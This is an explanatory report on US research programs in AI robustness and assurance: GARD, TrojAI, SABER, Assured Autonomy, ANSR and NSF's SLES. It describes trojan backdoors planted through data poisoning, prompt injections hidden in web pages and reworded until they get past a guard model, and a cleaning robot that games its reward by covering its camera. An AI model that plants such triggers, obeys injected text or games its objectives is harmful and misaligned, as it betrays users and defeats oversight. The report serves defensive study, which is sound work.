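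In every phase, the theory teams had to make progress on at least one of four problems: how to measure robustness better, what causes vulnerability, which situations can be defended at all, and how much computing a defense needs. The third was an open question because some recent theory suggested that attacks on deep networks might be unavoidable. The defense teams all had to protect systems that interpret still images, plus audio, video or both. They could defend against altered inputs, poisoned training data, or both.

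Intel led one team with Georgia Tech, under a four-year agreement that it described as multimillion-dollar. The team checked whether a detector's answers are coherent in space, time and meaning. For example, something is probably wrong if the software identifies a bus in one video frame and a bird in the same place in the next, or a stop sign in the middle of a lake. This is more general than a defense against one known attack, because the check doesn't depend on how the attacker made the change. But a sticker that moves with the object could still fool the check by producing the same wrong answer in every frame.

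Bruce Draper, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, later took over the program. On the Open Source Initiative podcast *How to secure AI systems*, he said that it had about 15 partners and that universities did most of the work. They produced most of the defense algorithms, while organizations such as IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing. He thought Silicon Valley had neglected the problem partly because a bad film recommendation hurts nobody. Although the program's name implied a stronger result, he did not expect any defense to be "perfect forever."

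### Tools for testing a defense

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) released the program's tools to the public. There were four main ones:

- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defenses for people who build models. IBM's library existed before GARD, and Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the program "made it better."
- Armory is a testbed for people who evaluate models. It uses ART's attacks and runs them in set scenarios, so that other researchers can repeat a test.
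- APRICOT is a dataset for studying adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene to confuse software that detects objects. Patches are plainly visible, so they don't depend on the rule about tiny changes.
- Google's self-study repository contains defenses that its authors know to be broken. Researchers practice by finding out why each one fails.

The last of these is a direct response to the 18 failed defenses. DARPA was paying researchers to learn how to test their own ideas properly, which is probably more useful than another defense.

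To test a defense in Armory, a researcher chooses a scenario, which fixes the data, the task and the attack, including how long the attacker may search. Armory runs the model on clean inputs and then on attacked ones, with and without the defense. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives some public baseline results. CARLA simulates city driving, and the attacker places a patch in the scene. The figures below come from a test set of 20.

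| Detector's performance | Clean, no defense | Clean, with defense | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall detection score (0 to 1) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Real objects found | 94% | 94% | 75% | 83% |
| Imaginary objects per image | 1.0 | 1.45 | 22.55 | 13.70 |

The patch made the detector report more than 22 nonexistent objects per image. The defense restored 0.07 of the 0.40 that the attack had taken from the overall score, or about 18 percent. DARPA's last-phase targets for images were to triple the old defense's gain and to recover 95 percent of the loss. If this defense is the old one in DARPA's formulas, a new defense would have had to raise the score under attack to 0.71 to meet the first target and to 0.88 to meet the second.

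In an earlier set of figures from Armory, a defense lowered a detector's score both on clean images and under attack. The undefended detector scored 0.76 on clean images and 0.68 against a weaker patch, while the defended one scored 0.72 and 0.66. DIBD, DARPA's comparison with the old defense, also fails here. Because the old defense's gain is negative, a new one that worked well would get a negative score.

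These are baseline results, and they do not show how well the funded teams did. DARPA's program page, *GARD*, lists the tools but gives no scores against the program's targets. Matt Turek, who had managed XAI and was by then deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said in March 2024 that the program had built state-of-the-art defenses, but he gave no figures in the remarks reported in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. He also said that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which spreads AI across the department and could adapt them to military uses. That transfer is weaker evidence of success than a military system that uses the tools. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the program in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

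### Did the physical-world tests meet the objection?

DARPA required at least one evaluation in the physical world in each phase, and called physical attacks "of prime importance to real systems." These attacks matter because some defenses only protect an image that is already inside the computer, and a patch, such as a sticker on a street sign, gets around them. Patches also let the attacker make large, visible changes, as Gilmer and colleagues had said real attackers would.

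But one test per phase means as few as three in four years, with digital tests and simulations making up the rest. The choice of subject is a bigger problem. Draper recalled on the podcast that attackers had fooled a commercial malware detector as early as 2017, and Gilmer and colleagues had also identified malware and spam as areas with real, motivated attackers. Yet GARD's compulsory subject was images, and its scenario that worried Draper most was an enemy making a city full of self-driving cars crash. That is worth preparing for, but it raises the old question of why the enemy wouldn't do something simpler.

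GARD's rule against inventing attacks also fits poorly with the lesson of the 18 defenses, that a new defense needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. DARPA left this to the developers of the Armory testbed, who were to adapt published attacks to each scenario. They seem to have understood the problem. In the CARLA results, they gave no defended score for one patch attack because their version of the defense did not let the attacker compute gradients through the image compression. Omitting the score was the better choice, since it would have made the defense look stronger than it was.

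### Sabotage before delivery

The attacker in TrojAI acts earlier, while the model is being trained. IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)* gives the example of software learning to read traffic signs. The attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled as a speed limit sign. The finished model reads ordinary signs correctly and so passes its tests, but when the attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign, the model reads it as a speed limit sign. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives a military example, in which software that tells soldiers from civilians could learn to treat anyone wearing a particular patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the owner will notice the errors.

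Unlike an attacker in GARD, who uses adversarial examples to exploit a weakness that a finished model already has, an attacker in TrojAI puts the weakness there. The most common way to do this is to poison the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites research on language models in which poisoning 0.1 percent of the initial training data was enough for three of four kinds of attack to survive later safety training. An attacker with access to the model can also edit its weights directly, and for one such method 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts were enough.

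TrojAI's threat model was clearer than most of those Gilmer and colleagues had criticized. An agency buys or downloads a model, cannot see its training data, and has to decide whether to trust it. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a public model, adds a trojan, and re-uploads it under a similar name. The program began in 2020, and an extension in 2022 added the task of removing trojans. Its teams included researchers from Purdue, Indiana, Boston University and the University of California, San Diego. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the testing, with help from three other research institutions.

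### Scoring the detectors

NIST's testers and their partners trained 19,264 models for the program, about half of them with trojans. In each round they published some models, labeled clean or trojaned, for teams to learn from, and kept others secret. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package. NIST ran the detector offline on the secret models, and it returned the probability that each one contained a trojan. The results went on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter.

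Most detectors worked in one of two ways. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, without running the model. Trigger inversion works backward from each possible wrong answer, searching for a small pattern that makes the model give that answer on many different inputs. An unusually small and effective pattern is probably a planted trigger. Trigger inversion takes much more computing, and it was arguably the more successful approach, especially as models grew.

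The first scoring method, cross-entropy, distracted the teams because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gave a clean model a 90 percent chance of having a trojan received a penalty of 2.3, and one that said 99 percent received 4.6, while one that always answered 50 percent received only 0.7. Teams therefore put a lot of effort into adjusting their probabilities and avoided extreme ones. IARPA later switched its main measure to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

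| Round | What the models did | Best AUC from trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judged the sentiment of text | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answered questions | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Detected objects in images | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classified images | 0.86 |
| July 2023 | Moved through a simulated world | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Spotted hostile network traffic | 0.71 |
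| April 2024 | Generated text (language models) | 1.00 |

The table suggests that detection can work well, but it makes the method look better than it is. Reese and colleagues list these scores for 17 rounds and say that the method performed acceptably in more than half of all rounds, so the table probably leaves out its failures. The language-model round also had only 12 secret models.

A detector's usefulness also depends on how many of the models it checks are trojaned. Suppose it catches 90 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If 500 of 1,000 models have trojans, it raises 500 alarms, of which 450 are correct. If only 10 have trojans, which is still a lot for a real collection, it raises 108 alarms, of which 9 are correct. The testers' half-and-half mix was a sensible way to compare detectors, but a buyer with few trojaned models would spend most of their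 time on false alarms.

### What the final report concedes

False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these as if somebody had planted them. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. A detector that flags such a model is wrong under the program's scoring, but it may have found something the owner should worry about. This result blurs the distinction between a sabotaged model and a merely bad one.

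Detectors also tended to learn features specific to one round. The testers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. One team did well in its own round and poorly in the others, although another team's later entries generalized better. The teams had to do substantial new work each time they moved from images to text.

The testers' most revealing experiment used triggers that don't always work. In the April 2024 round, IARPA counted a language model as trojaned only if its triggers succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly may not need triggers that reliable. So the testers took the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, and ran them on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case was about as good as guessing. In a similar test on question-answering models,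 the typical detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC. Gilmer and colleagues' point about who moves first applies here. In TrojAI the attacker moved first, and the teams got labeled examples of the attacker's work. A real saboteur could study the published detectors before planting a trojan.

Removing a trojan proved harder than finding one. The program scored removal by "fidelity," which multiplies two fractions:

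- the share of the attack's success rate that the repair eliminates
- the share of the model's original accuracy that remains afterward

If a repair cuts a trigger's success from 100 to 20 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On models that classify street signs, a method from the research institute SRI scored above 0.9. On language models, the best entry in a late 2024 snapshot of the leaderboard scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about two times in three after its repairs. NIST's own sample program, written mainly to show teams how to package a submission, scored 0.45. Another entry cut the triggers' success to about 40 percent, but it also cut the models' score on a four-option general knowledge test to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing.

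Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain a trojan has been completely removed. They call large language models a "security crisis" because the possible text triggers are so numerous and can be as subtle as a topic of conversation. They also admit that they engaged outside researchers less than they had hoped. They had reasons to make the program look good, which makes these admissions somewhat more credible, although warning of a crisis also supports their request for more research. Their largest models had 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, far fewer than leading commercial systems have.

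### From the laboratory to the battlefield

In March 2025 DARPA invited proposals for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). According to DARPA's *HR001125S0009 SABER*, the program aims to assemble and use tools for "red teaming", which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find out how it fails. The targets are AI-enabled battlefield systems, including autonomous ground and air vehicles. *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025), from Military & Aerospace Electronics, lists poisoned training data, physical patches and model theft among the threats.

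GARD excluded attacks on military systems, model theft and ordinary computer security, whereas SABER focuses on military systems, includes model theft and lets an attacker tamper with the computer on which the model runs. DARPA's reason for the new program is that most attacks have been demonstrated in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model, so the results don't necessarily show how well an attack would work in a real operation. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar criticism seven years earlier, and GARD had not resolved it.

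Some academic work has moved in the same direction. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used patches in the CARLA simulator to try to stop or steer entire driving systems that others had built, without changing the code. Earlier studies had often attacked the image-recognition model alone, but fooling one component doesn't necessarily make the car crash.

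SABER does not cover language models, which most worried TrojAI's managers. When a bidder asked about them, DARPA answered in the *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the program is about discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect rather than generate. Reese and colleagues say that other DARPA and IARPA programs are intended to continue TrojAI's work, but they do not name the programs.

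The language-model equivalent of a sticker on a stop sign is a prompt injection, text that an attacker hides in a web page so that an AI agent reading it will follow the attacker's instructions. One defense is a second model that screens what the agent reads. *WARD* (2026) describes such a guard and reports that training it on a fixed set of attacks was not enough, because an attacker can watch how the guard responds and reword the text. The researchers therefore trained it against another model that rewrites its injections until ten have got past the guard for each website, then used those ten to update the guard. This training includes an attacker who adapts to the defense, which the 18 failed defenses lacked.

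## What did the assured-autonomy programs ask of machines that learn?

DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program in August 2017. While GARD and TrojAI dealt with deliberate attacks on models, Assured Autonomy dealt mostly with machines that could fail dangerously without an attacker, such as a drone that meets conditions its training data did not include. DARPA wanted evidence that such a machine would stay safe, and wanted it updated as the machine and its surroundings changed. Teams tried the idea on a taxiing aircraft, an Army vehicle and an undersea robot, but DARPA published few measurements. Researchers can now prove useful facts about small neural networks in minutes, but they are still far from doing this for large language models.

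### Why testing was not enough

Engineers have traditionally shown that an aircraft or a braking system is safe by following a strict design process and then testing the result. DARPA (2017) saw two problems with applying this approach to machines that learn. The standards assume that a person is in control and that the system stops changing after deployment. If a component keeps learning, the engineers have tested only an earlier version of it.

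The program's manager, Sandeep Neema, illustrated the difference with brakes. Engineers can provide safety evidence for electronic brakes that a driver operates with a pedal, but not yet for a car that brakes by itself, using a neural network to monitor the road and another learned part to model how the car responds. DARPA calls parts like these, whose behavior was learned from data, the learning-enabled components of a larger machine.

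Trials are a weak way to rule out rare accidents. After *n* trials without an accident, one can say with 95 percent confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3/*n*, so a hundred such trials cannot rule out a rate of nearly 3 percent. In *Assured Autonomy*, his briefing for bidders, Neema (2017) cited a RAND Corporation estimate that running a machine for long enough to compare its accident rate with a human driver's would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA thought it gave little confidence about rare disasters.

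The military wanted machines it could send out without constant supervision. The program also had a civilian side, since its aims included unmanned aircraft that share controlled airspace with passenger planes, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017).

### Evidence with conditions attached

DARPA asked for *continual assurance*, which its program page, *Assured Autonomy*, describes as assurance that engineers give provisionally when they design a system, then monitor and update while it operates. Suppose an aircraft taxis by itself. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the taxiway's center line, and a controller uses that estimate to steer.

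1. **Design-time verification.** Before the aircraft moves, engineers prove that it will stay within 5 meters of the center line as long as the network's estimate is never wrong by more than 1 meter. Neema called this conditional evidence, because it counts only while the condition holds.
2. **Runtime monitoring.** Software on the aircraft checks whether the condition still seems to hold. It can't measure the network's error directly, since an aircraft that knew its exact position wouldn't need the network. It looks for warning signs instead, such as images unlike those in the training data.
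3. **Fallback control.** If the monitor raises an alarm, a simpler controller that engineers already trust takes over and slows or stops the aircraft.
4. **An assurance case.** This is a structured argument that connects a claim, such as "the aircraft will not leave the taxiway," to the evidence for it. Engineers normally finish it before a system enters service. DARPA wanted a dynamic one, which software would re-evaluate during operation. When the camera monitor raises an alarm, the proof from step 1 stops counting and confidence in the claim falls.

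Neema gave bidders target numbers for illustration and asked them to propose their own measures. The "dimensions" in the table are the quantities that describe the system's state, such as position, speed and heading.

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that tools can verify | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
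| Extra computing for the monitors | No figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | No figure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth as many | A hundredth | A thousandth |

The last row would leave 10 to 100 physical trials. Under the 3/*n* rule, so few trials provide almost no statistical evidence, and nearly all the confidence would have to come from the proofs and monitors. If the engineers' model of the world were wrong, there would be few trials to reveal it.

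The three phases were to last 18, 15 and 15 months, from 2018 to 2022. As in GARD, DARPA separated testing from tool development, and the teams that supplied the test vehicles could not also win work on the assurance technology. Neema's example was an unmanned ship that had to avoid collisions and follow another vessel, learning its crew's evasive tactics while obeying the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

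### A proof about a very small network

Step 1 requires a proof about a neural network. Many networks consist largely of weighted sums and a simple operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Consider a tiny network that takes a number *x* between −1 and 1 and computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Suppose we need to prove that *y* is always below 1.5. Testing a thousand values of *x* would not prove it, because *y* could be 1.5 or more at a value we skipped. The simplest method that covers every value is to work out a range for each part. ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that *y* is below 1.5, because the method lets both parts equal 1 at once, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

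Splitting the problem at *x* = 0 fixes this. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second part is 0, so *y* equals *x* and lies between 0 and 1. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first part is 0 and *y* again lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover everything, so *y* never exceeds 1, which completes the proof. Verification tools use the same method, called "branch and bound." They calculate a range, stop if it is good enough, and otherwise split the problem and repeat the calculation on each piece.

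The number of pieces makes this hard. Every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative creates two cases, so *n* of them can create up to 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty can give about a million, and 100 can give more than 10³⁰. Dividing up the inputs instead is no easier. Splitting each of 5 inputs into ten intervals makes 100,000 boxes, but doing the same for a small color photograph with 3,072 inputs would make 10³⁰⁷².

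Better ranges reduce the need to split. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is never above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is never above (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to exactly 1 because *x* cancels out. This proves that *y* is at most 1 without any splitting, because the lines preserve the dependence of both parts on the same *x*. The strongest current tools carry lines like these through a whole network and split only where the result is still too loose. In a deep network the looseness accumulates, so they still split a lot.

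Choosing the ranges more cleverly is unlikely to remove the problem entirely. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems in which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned logic puzzles into networks. Solving a puzzle means determining whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Checking the network is equivalent to solving the puzzle, and no known method solves every such puzzle quickly.

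### What the teams demonstrated

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three demonstrations at the end of the first phase. The one it covers in most detail used a small aircraft and a simulator from Boeing. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the company SGT supplied the assurance technology, including Berkeley's VerifAI, a toolkit for designing and analyzing systems with learned components. During taxiing, the software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the camera image became noisy or obscured, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

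Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. On Boeing's taxiing system, it demonstrated a learned component with a simulated defect and a monitor that intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This is probably the most direct test of the program's idea, because the learned component was faulty and the aircraft's safety depended on the rest of the system.

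HRL Laboratories worked with the Army on an off-road vehicle. The team's tools calculated situations in which a neural network would be unsafe, and the team confirmed the unsafe behavior in simulation. On the real vehicle, a learned component distinguished ground from obstacles in laser scans, and the team verified some of its mathematical properties.

Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected seafloor infrastructure without a map. Vanderbilt built a set of linked tools for designing, training and verifying learned components. DARPA says the vehicle needed significantly less time and energy for the test mission but gives no figures.

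Two other teams published less about their results. *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* puts SRI's funding at $2.02 million, one of the few amounts on record for this program. SRI used the money to develop TrinityAI, which was meant to make models trustworthy, resistant to attack and interpretable. Those aims are close to the combined aims of XAI and GARD, and SRI also worked on XAI and TrojAI. *Assured Learning* describes a plan by the software company Galois, with Purdue, Oregon State, Rice and the University of Texas at Austin. They planned to train networks in a way that makes them provably correct, generate tests automatically, and write monitors in Copilot, a programming language Galois created with NASA.

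The demonstrations show that monitoring and fallback control can work together on real machines, but not how often the monitors missed a danger or stopped a vehicle for no reason. DARPA's account does not compare the results with Neema's target numbers. Neema said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

The clearest evidence about the mathematical side comes from a yearly competition among verification tools, which began in 2020. The organizers run every tool on the same problems, with a time limit for each problem. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving that a rule holds or for finding an input that breaks it, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The table gives the best result by any one tool on four of the 2026 problem sets.

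| Problem set | Network size | Inputs | Average time limit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters | 5 | About 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | About 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust | Not given | Not given | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |

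The aircraft problems come from a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues, whose software took seconds to days on the problems it solved and never finished others. In 2026, three tools solved all 186. The second row shows that the number of inputs matters at least as much as the number of parameters, since networks with millions of parameters can be manageable when only five inputs vary. The 80 percent on photographs slightly understates the tools' ability, because the team that proposed those problems had removed the images that a basic method could already handle.

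Larger networks appear in the competition, but with heavy restrictions. One problem set uses VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, a talk that used Vanderbilt's tools, gives an earlier result for the same network. The proof took 574 seconds but covered changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, far less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the problem setters built image classifiers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which classified about 60 percent of images correctly.

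*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further, to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It reports a guarantee about the model's next-word prediction for 20 of 50 samples, under one small range of changes. But the researchers chose the safety margin by experiment, doubling a calculated error because smaller multipliers had let false guarantees through, so the result is strong evidence but not a strict proof. GPT-2 is also tiny compared with the language models companies sell in 2026.

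Even the strict tools make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool did so 94 times, and the winner did so once. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs that other software can check. Proofs used in an aircraft's assurance case should probably meet that requirement too.

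DARPA's money reached this field through several channels. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists Vanderbilt's NNV among the program's products, and another entry closely matches Marabou, a later verifier from Katz and colleagues. NNV ranked fifth of seven in the 2025 verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it ranked fifth of 13, and its successor n2v ranked eighth. The 2026 organizers also acknowledge support from the Air Force, DARPA's later program ANSR, and the NSF, which has its own grants for safety guarantees. Two companies paid for the computing.

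α,β-CROWN, the winner in both years, comes from a group led by the University of Illinois, and none of the portal's descriptions seems to fit it. Teams from Germany, France, Britain, Australia and India also took part. Katz's 2017 paper appeared before the DARPA teams began work, so the field already existed when the program started. The program probably contributed more to extending proofs from networks to vehicles than to the proofs about networks.

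Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the second-place tool in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It solved 3,108 problems, and the winner solved 3,164. This suggests that building such tools is becoming much less work, though Vibecheck draws on techniques that other groups had published over many years.

### Combining learning with logic

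In June 2022, DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) invited proposals for a successor and assessed the first program. It reported that the tools had become good at finding defects in learned components, but that the only way to repair a defect was to retrain the network, which might not remove it and might not help in new situations. Monitors and fallback control kept the machine safe, but falling back too often would prevent it from finishing its mission.

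If a monitor checks 10 images a second and wrongly rejects only 1 in 10,000, the vehicle will stop for no reason about every 17 minutes. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce these stops but let more real dangers through. Reducing both false stops and missed dangers requires a better monitor or a better learned component, and ANSR chose to improve the component.

DARPA proposed joining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses things people can write down and inspect, such as rules, maps and equations. Neural networks handle messy images well but are limited to what they learn from their training data. Symbolic systems handle uncertainty badly, but they can apply background knowledge, and engineers can analyze them with established methods. The solicitation sketches one combination in which software alternates between adjusting the network to fit the data and searching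 for a set of known equations or small programs that reproduces the same data. In one study it cited, a system learned its behavior as a short, readable program and did not crash in an unfamiliar environment.

The test was more openly military than anything in Assured Autonomy. An unmanned aircraft would survey a crowded city by itself, work out who was friendly, hostile or neutral, and map threats and safe routes. It would also carry an "effects payload," a term that can cover weapons, but a human would control its release. A separate team would attack the safety claims, for instance by changing the kinds of people and vehicles in a scene, and DARPA wanted performance to fall by less than 5 percent.

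DARPA also argued that the industry's reliance on ever larger models was unsustainable. That argument looks weak so far, because the industry is still making larger models four years later. DARPA's other argument, that military systems often have little data and limited computing power, still applies to a small aircraft.

DARPA continued this approach in February 2026 when it launched Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA). According to Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, the agency objects that companies add reasoning tools to a language model as an afterthought, which gives weak assurance. CLARA is meant to combine small learned and logical components into one system, with logical proofs that people can follow and computers can check in reasonable time.

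SOLIR (Stochastic Ontology for Learning: Information Theory Meets Rule-Based Reasoning) is a university project under the Pentagon's MURI scheme. Ventsias (2026) describes it as a five-year, $7.5 million award led by Salim El Rouayheb at Rutgers, with researchers from Maryland, MIT, Drexel and the University of Illinois Chicago. They will study how to represent a body of concepts and rules, update it, and compress it without losing what a system needs to reason. They will also study how several AI systems can share such knowledge over poor connections, a common problem for military units and emergency services. The team plans to release open-source software and try it on autonomous vehicles and emergency response.

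### Who writes the specification?

All of this work faces the objection that correct behavior is often impossible to define precisely. A proof about a network shows that every input in one set produces an output in another set, and somebody has to define both sets. That is possible for collision warnings, where the inputs are five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. Nobody can write such a definition for "give good medical advice." Even "a pedestrian is in this picture" has no definition in terms of pixels, and if it had one, engineers could program it directly and would not need a learned component. The problem is worse for aircraft because, as Collins Aerospace points out, civil certification requires a complete specification of correct behavior before a system operates. DARPA conceded part of the objection in the ANSR solicitation, calling common sense intractable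 to write down and citing Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that still falls short on many real tasks.

One reply is to specify the accident to avoid instead of the task to perform. There is no formula for reading an image of a taxiway, but "do not hit anything" is easy to state, and the position of every obstacle is known in a simulator. This works well for vehicles, which explains why the programs concentrated on them. It works less well outside the simulator, where the monitor has to detect obstacles through the same kind of imperfect sensors.

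Another option is to require consistency. Most of the image problems in the competition require only that the network's answer stay the same when the pixels change a little. This avoids having to define a pedestrian, but a network that confidently and consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a lamppost can satisfy the rule. A third option is to use a second network to model the world. In the competition's vehicle pictures, one network draws a car at a stated distance and another estimates the distance from the picture, so the rule can be written in terms of distance. The proof's value then depends on how accurate the drawings are.

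ANSR settled for partial guarantees. Its teams had to map the conditions in which a proof holds, estimate the risk everywhere else, and allow for specifications that change with the mission. That seems the most realistic approach, and an accurate map of where the proof stops holding would be useful to an operator in itself. But DARPA also invited teams to consider relaxing a specification so that a proof would cover more conditions, and a team under pressure to show progress could relax it until the proof guaranteed little.

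Researchers have also tried to extend the method to language. For a competition problem set called safeNLP, Marco Casadio and colleagues took questions such as whether a user is talking to a robot, produced many rewordings of each, and converted them into lists of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around each group, and the task is to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box as the same kind of question. A rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that turned the sentences into numbers. Casadio and colleagues suggest such a network could filter what people type before it reaches a chatbot. The proof would then apply to the filter, but the chatbot's answers would still have no specification.

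## What did the US National Science Foundation pay for?

In February 2023 NSF invited universities to apply for about $20 million in grants for research on the safety of systems that use machine learning. Under the program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), NSF asked for much the same kind of evidence as DARPA did under Assured Autonomy. But SLES was civilian, and part of the money came from a private funder concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Most of the first grants still went to work on robots, vehicles and other machines, and only two of the 11 projects were mainly about models like ChatGPT. NSF has since closed the call and cancelled more than a thousand grants across the sciences. It is unclear whether any of them were SLES grants.

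### What counted as safe

NSF wrote in its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, that developers have to ensure that "when deployed, undesirable system behaviors do not arise." These behaviors include obvious failures, such as crashes and wrong predictions, and two kinds that ordinary testing can miss. A system may report high confidence in conditions it has never encountered, or it may succeed at the wrong goal, which NSF called "competently achieving unintended objectives." For instance, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera sees no dirt could learn to cover the camera.

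NSF asked for "rigorous evidence," which could be a mathematical proof or an analysis backed by experiments. It considered good scores on a fixed set of test examples weak evidence, because a system may encounter situations missing from the set. It also accepted that proving a guarantee for every possible input may be impossible. As a compromise, it proposed testing systems on data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions. For example, a team working on delivery drones would define a safe distance from people, state the worst wind and visibility it assumed, and simulate thousands of flights near those limits.

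Every proposal needed separate sections on the learned components, the reasons for the chosen idea of safety, the assumptions and techniques behind the guarantee, and the plan for validating it. If a proposal lacked one of these sections, NSF would return it without review. Larger projects also had to run experiments on an actual learned system.

Applicants chose their own definition of safety, so NSF did not have to write a specification, and applicants working on power grids and applicants working on chatbots could answer the same call. But nobody can compare their results, since NSF did not plan a common test like those in GARD and TrojAI.

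The two most important exclusions were research on defending systems against attackers, which was the whole subject of GARD and TrojAI, and research that improves safety mainly by improving ordinary performance. For example, a better training method that halved a car's errors in spotting pedestrians would make the car safer, but a project to develop it would not have qualified.

The performance exclusion caused a small dispute on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* said it ruled out work with "high capabilities externalities," meaning work that also makes AI more powerful. A commenter replied with a narrower reading, which fits the text better. On that reading, the exclusion covers only projects that do nothing more than make a system better at standard tasks, so a tool for understanding how models work could qualify even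 if developers mostly used it to build stronger models.

### What a philanthropic partner could influence

Open Philanthropy is a US grantmaker that mostly distributes the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total, and classed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence."

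Under the rules, NSF alone ran the peer review and decided on the awards. Its two partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, could observe the review, read the proposals, see the reviewers' comments with the names removed, and receive information from the projects' reports. Their employees could not join a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. Any influence they had on the research therefore had to come earlier, through the wording of the call.

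The LessWrong writer described "a year of negotiation" beforehand and called Open Philanthropy's support "essential to creating this opportunity." The call itself is the best evidence of what the negotiation achieved. It uses some language that is common in research on catastrophic AI risk but unusual in an engineering program, such as "unintended objectives" and "reverse-engineering" a model to find behavior that outside testing would miss. But the program description does not contain the word "catastrophic," and its examples of high-stakes uses are health care, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines.

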